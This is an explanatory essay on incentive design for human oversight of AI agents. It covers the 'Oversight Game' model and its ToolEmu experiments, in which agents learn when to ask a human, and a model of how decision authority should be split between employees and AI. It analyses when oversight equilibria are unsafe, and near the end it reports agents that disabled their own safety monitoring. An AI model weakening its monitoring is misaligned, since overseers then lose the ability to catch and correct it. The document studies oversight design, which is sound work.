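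Now suppose the agent can identify the riskiest third of its actions, which have a 25% chance of harm, and asks only about those. Each careful reading then prevents 8.3 in harm. The reviewer's fifth of that is 1.66, which outweighs the effort, so the reviewer does better by reading carefully. The agent also benefits, because asking a careful reader about one of these actions is worth 4.8, whereas asking someone who skims would be worse than dropping the action.

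Holding reviewers responsible for more of the harm also gives them a reason to carry out the review, but it can lead them to block too much. A reviewer who is blamed for every disaster and never for a delay does best by rejecting anything doubtful. For the reviewer to want the same decisions as the company, the reviewer has to bear the same share of the losses from false blocks as of the harm from unsafe approvals.

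### The Oversight Game

In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), an agent whose behaviour is fixed proposes an action at each of a series of steps. A control layer around the agent chooses whether to "play" (go ahead) or "ask", and the human simultaneously chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee".

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | Action goes ahead | Action goes ahead |
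| Agent asks | Action goes ahead | Human can keep or replace the action, or shut the agent down |

Review happens only if the agent asks for it and the human chooses to carry it out. The human can't stop an agent that acts without asking, because Overman and Bayati want to study what makes an agent defer voluntarily where forced intervention is impractical. The off-switch game is a special case of their model, with one step and a human who always oversees and can only permit the action or shut the agent down. In their model, though, the agent learns from rewards when to ask, so it doesn't need to be uncertain about what the human wants in order to defer.

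Their main result applies to Markov potential games, in which each player's expected value from the whole series of steps has two parts:

V_agent = Φ + D_agent

V_human = Φ + D_human

Φ is the same for the human and the agent. D_agent depends only on what the human does, and D_human only on what the agent does. If the agent switches from asking to playing at one step and doesn't lose by it, Φ can't have fallen, because the switch doesn't affect D_agent. The human could then lose only through D_human. Overman and Bayati rule this out with the "ask-burden assumption", under which D_human never falls when the agent stops asking, so the human gets no separate benefit from being asked. It follows that if the agent gains by acting more autonomously, the human doesn't lose (Theorem 1).

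The assumption can fail in ordinary workplaces. An engineer may learn how a system works by answering an agent's questions, and a contractor may be paid per review. Either could be worse off when the agent stops asking, even if its decisions are just as good.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the two players the same reward:

R = −λ · (unsafe action) − c_ask · (agent asks) − c_over · (human oversees)

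Each bracket is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, and λ is the penalty for an unsafe action. Theorem 1 is true almost by definition when the rewards are identical, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge. The difficult part is ensuring that a real agent and a real person have the same rewards.

Theorem 2 assumes that at least one policy never leads to an unsafe action from a given starting point. Among such policies, the one with the least costly oversight is stable, meaning that neither side can improve the shared reward by changing its own behaviour while staying safe.

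But unsafe policies can be stable too. Suppose the agent always plays and the human always trusts. If the agent alone starts asking, the human still trusts, so the same actions go ahead and asking only adds a cost. If the human alone starts overseeing, the agent never asks, so overseeing only adds a cost. Neither gains by changing alone, however high the penalty for harm. Overman and Bayati show that, with one further assumption, a high enough penalty makes the best policy safe. However, the convergence theorem they rely on guarantees only that training will approach a stable policy, which may not be the best one.

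Theorem 3 limits how much safety can cost in finished work. If each correction loses at most ε in task value compared with the original agent, the total loss is at most

ε / (1 − γ)

where γ is the weight on each later step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 10. That is the entire reward for reaching the goal in Overman and Bayati's first experiment, so the guarantee can be very loose. It also doesn't cover shutdowns unless stopping is nearly as good as continuing.

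### Two programs learn when to ask

In the first experiment, Overman and Bayati trained an agent to take efficient paths to a goal on a 10-by-12 grid, then put lava in three places along its route. The simulated human could recognise lava but didn't know where the goal was, and corrected the agent by choosing a random safe move. The penalty was 50 for an unsafe step and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing.

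At first, about 15% of the measured behaviour violated the safety rule, and both players intervened on about half of the steps. Violations fell to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and interventions settled at 28.2% of steps. The simulated human could therefore make the agent safe without being good at the agent's task. However, intervening on more than a quarter of steps is a lot of supervision, and the simulated human always recognised the danger.

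When overseeing lowered the human's private reward by 0.5 and asking lowered the agent's by only 0.05, the agent asked on about 40% of steps and the human oversaw about 32%. The human therefore didn't oversee at least 8% of steps on which the agent asked, but there were still no violations. Overman and Bayati prove a weaker version of Theorem 1 for such cases. If private rewards differ from the shared one by at most κ per step, the human can lose no more than 4κ/(1 − γ) when the agent gains by playing. With κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, that limit is 200, which equals the penalty for four steps into lava.

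The larger experiment used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark of AI assistants that use tools such as email and payment services. In one, a user asks the assistant to give party guests access to a smart lock from 8 p.m. but doesn't say when the access should end. Claude Opus 4.5 converted each scenario into a short series of safe and risky steps and assigned the probabilities of harm. Asking and overseeing cost 3 each, and a risky step was always safe if the agent asked and the human oversaw.

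Overman and Bayati simulated both the human and the agent, using one copy of a Qwen model with 30.5 billion parameters for each role. They trained the two copies separately on 114 scenarios and tested them on the other 30.

| Choice | Start of training | End of training, average | Range over 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent asks at risky steps | about 85% | 99.4% | 97.9–100% |
| "Human" oversees at risky steps | about 85% | 99.8% | 98–100% |
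| Agent asks at safe steps | 40–50% | 3.9% | 0–19.3% |
| "Human" oversees at safe steps | 40–50% | 2.7% | 0–7% |

The average reward on the test scenarios rose from about −20 to +8.4, with a standard deviation of 2.1 between runs. During training it reached only +3.5 (standard deviation 3.4), because the models chose one action in ten at random to explore. Overman and Bayati describe the ten runs as the "successful" ones, so others may have failed.

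In the smart-lock scenario, selective asking has a higher expected reward than never asking or always asking. Never asking gives −32, because the likely harm outweighs the reward for finishing. Always asking gives about −18, because of the interaction costs of so many questions. Overman and Bayati put selective asking at about +21, but their figure leaves out some of the interaction costs and the 30% chance that the human halts the task. Calculated in the same way as always asking, selective asking gives between 10.5 and 12.6, which is still much higher than the other two.

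The models mostly learned to stop asking unnecessary questions. Before training, they already intervened at most risky steps, and their prompts told them to do so when an action was risky or the task was unclear. At the step that sets how long guests have access, acting alone has an expected penalty of 30. Asking adds a penalty of 3 for the agent, so it is worthwhile only if the human oversees more than about one time in ten. The same calculation applies to the human's decision to oversee. Both models started far above that level, but an agent paired with someone who nearly always trusts it could learn never to ask.

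The two models were also unusually well matched. They were copies of the same model and read almost the same description of each step, so they would tend to notice the same risks. Oversight also always works in these scenarios. If it prevented only 13.6% of the harm, the testers' catch rate, overseeing the access step would reduce the harm by 4.1 at a joint cost of 6, and the best policy would be never to ask at that step. Oversight there has to prevent at least 20% of the harm to be worthwhile. The experiment therefore shows that two programs can learn to coordinate, but not that people would make the arrangement safe.

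A shared reward is also hard to assume in deployed agents. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### Authority as a reason to make an effort

In Overman and Bayati's model, overseeing reduces the human's payoff by a fixed amount. In real work, how much effort people put into understanding a decision can depend on whether it is theirs to make. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a principal who can give authority to either an employee or an AI. The AI's choices are closer to what the principal wants, but giving it authority leaves the employee with less reason to put effort into finding out how good each option is.

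Suppose a company has to choose a supplier. When the AI works, it finds the best supplier for the company, which is worth 100 to the company. The employee can study the market to look for a personal favourite, which is worth 80 to the company. If neither finds a supplier, the company gets nothing. The employee gains 10 from the favourite and 5 from the AI's choice. The effort needed to find the favourite with probability e reduces the employee's payoff by 5e².

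Let v be the probability that the AI works. If the AI decides, the employee's research is useful only when the AI fails, so the employee's best effort is e = 1 − v. If the employee decides, the AI's choice is only a fallback, so the employee's best effort is e = 1 − v/2.

| AI's reliability v | Who decides | Employee's effort e | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | AI | 0.40 | 72.8 |
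| 60% | Employee | 0.70 | 74.0 |
| 90% | AI | 0.10 | 90.8 |
| 90% | Employee | 0.55 | 84.5 |

At 60% reliability, the company does better if the employee decides, even though the AI's choices are better when it works. Above about 67%, the AI should decide, because the employee's research no longer makes up for their less suitable choice. A company that sets the level of authority by comparing the AI's decisions with the employee's current ones would miss this effect, because the employee's decisions will change when authority shifts.

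Athey and colleagues also find that a principal who wants the employee's effort may invest less in the AI's reliability. In the example, if the employee decides, raising the AI's reliability from zero to 40% lowers the company's value from 80 to 72, because the employee relies on the fallback and studies less. The principal may even adopt a biased AI. If the AI's choices gave the employee nothing, the employee would always study the market, and the company's value at 60% reliability would rise from 74 to 80.

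Few companies would deliberately buy a worse agent to keep their staff alert, and above some level of reliability they would have no reason to. But the model offers an explanation for careless approval other than fatigue. A reviewer with the final say over a usually reliable agent loses little by accepting its choice unread. Breaks and rotation wouldn't change that, but giving the reviewer a larger stake in the result might.

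No contract can cover every situation. In contract theory, the branch of economics that studies agreements and incentives, the rights to decide whatever a contract leaves open are called residual control rights, and they are the authority that matters most here. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that owning an asset means holding these rights, and that whoever holds them has more reason to invest in the asset. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such incomplete contracts to an AI's objectives, which designers can't specify correctly for every situation. An agent's instructions have the same gaps. For example, a user may ask for old files to be deleted but mean only their own. An agent that treats silence as permission holds the residual control rights. If the agent must instead ask about anything the instructions don't cover, the user keeps those rights and so has a reason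 to know whose files they are.
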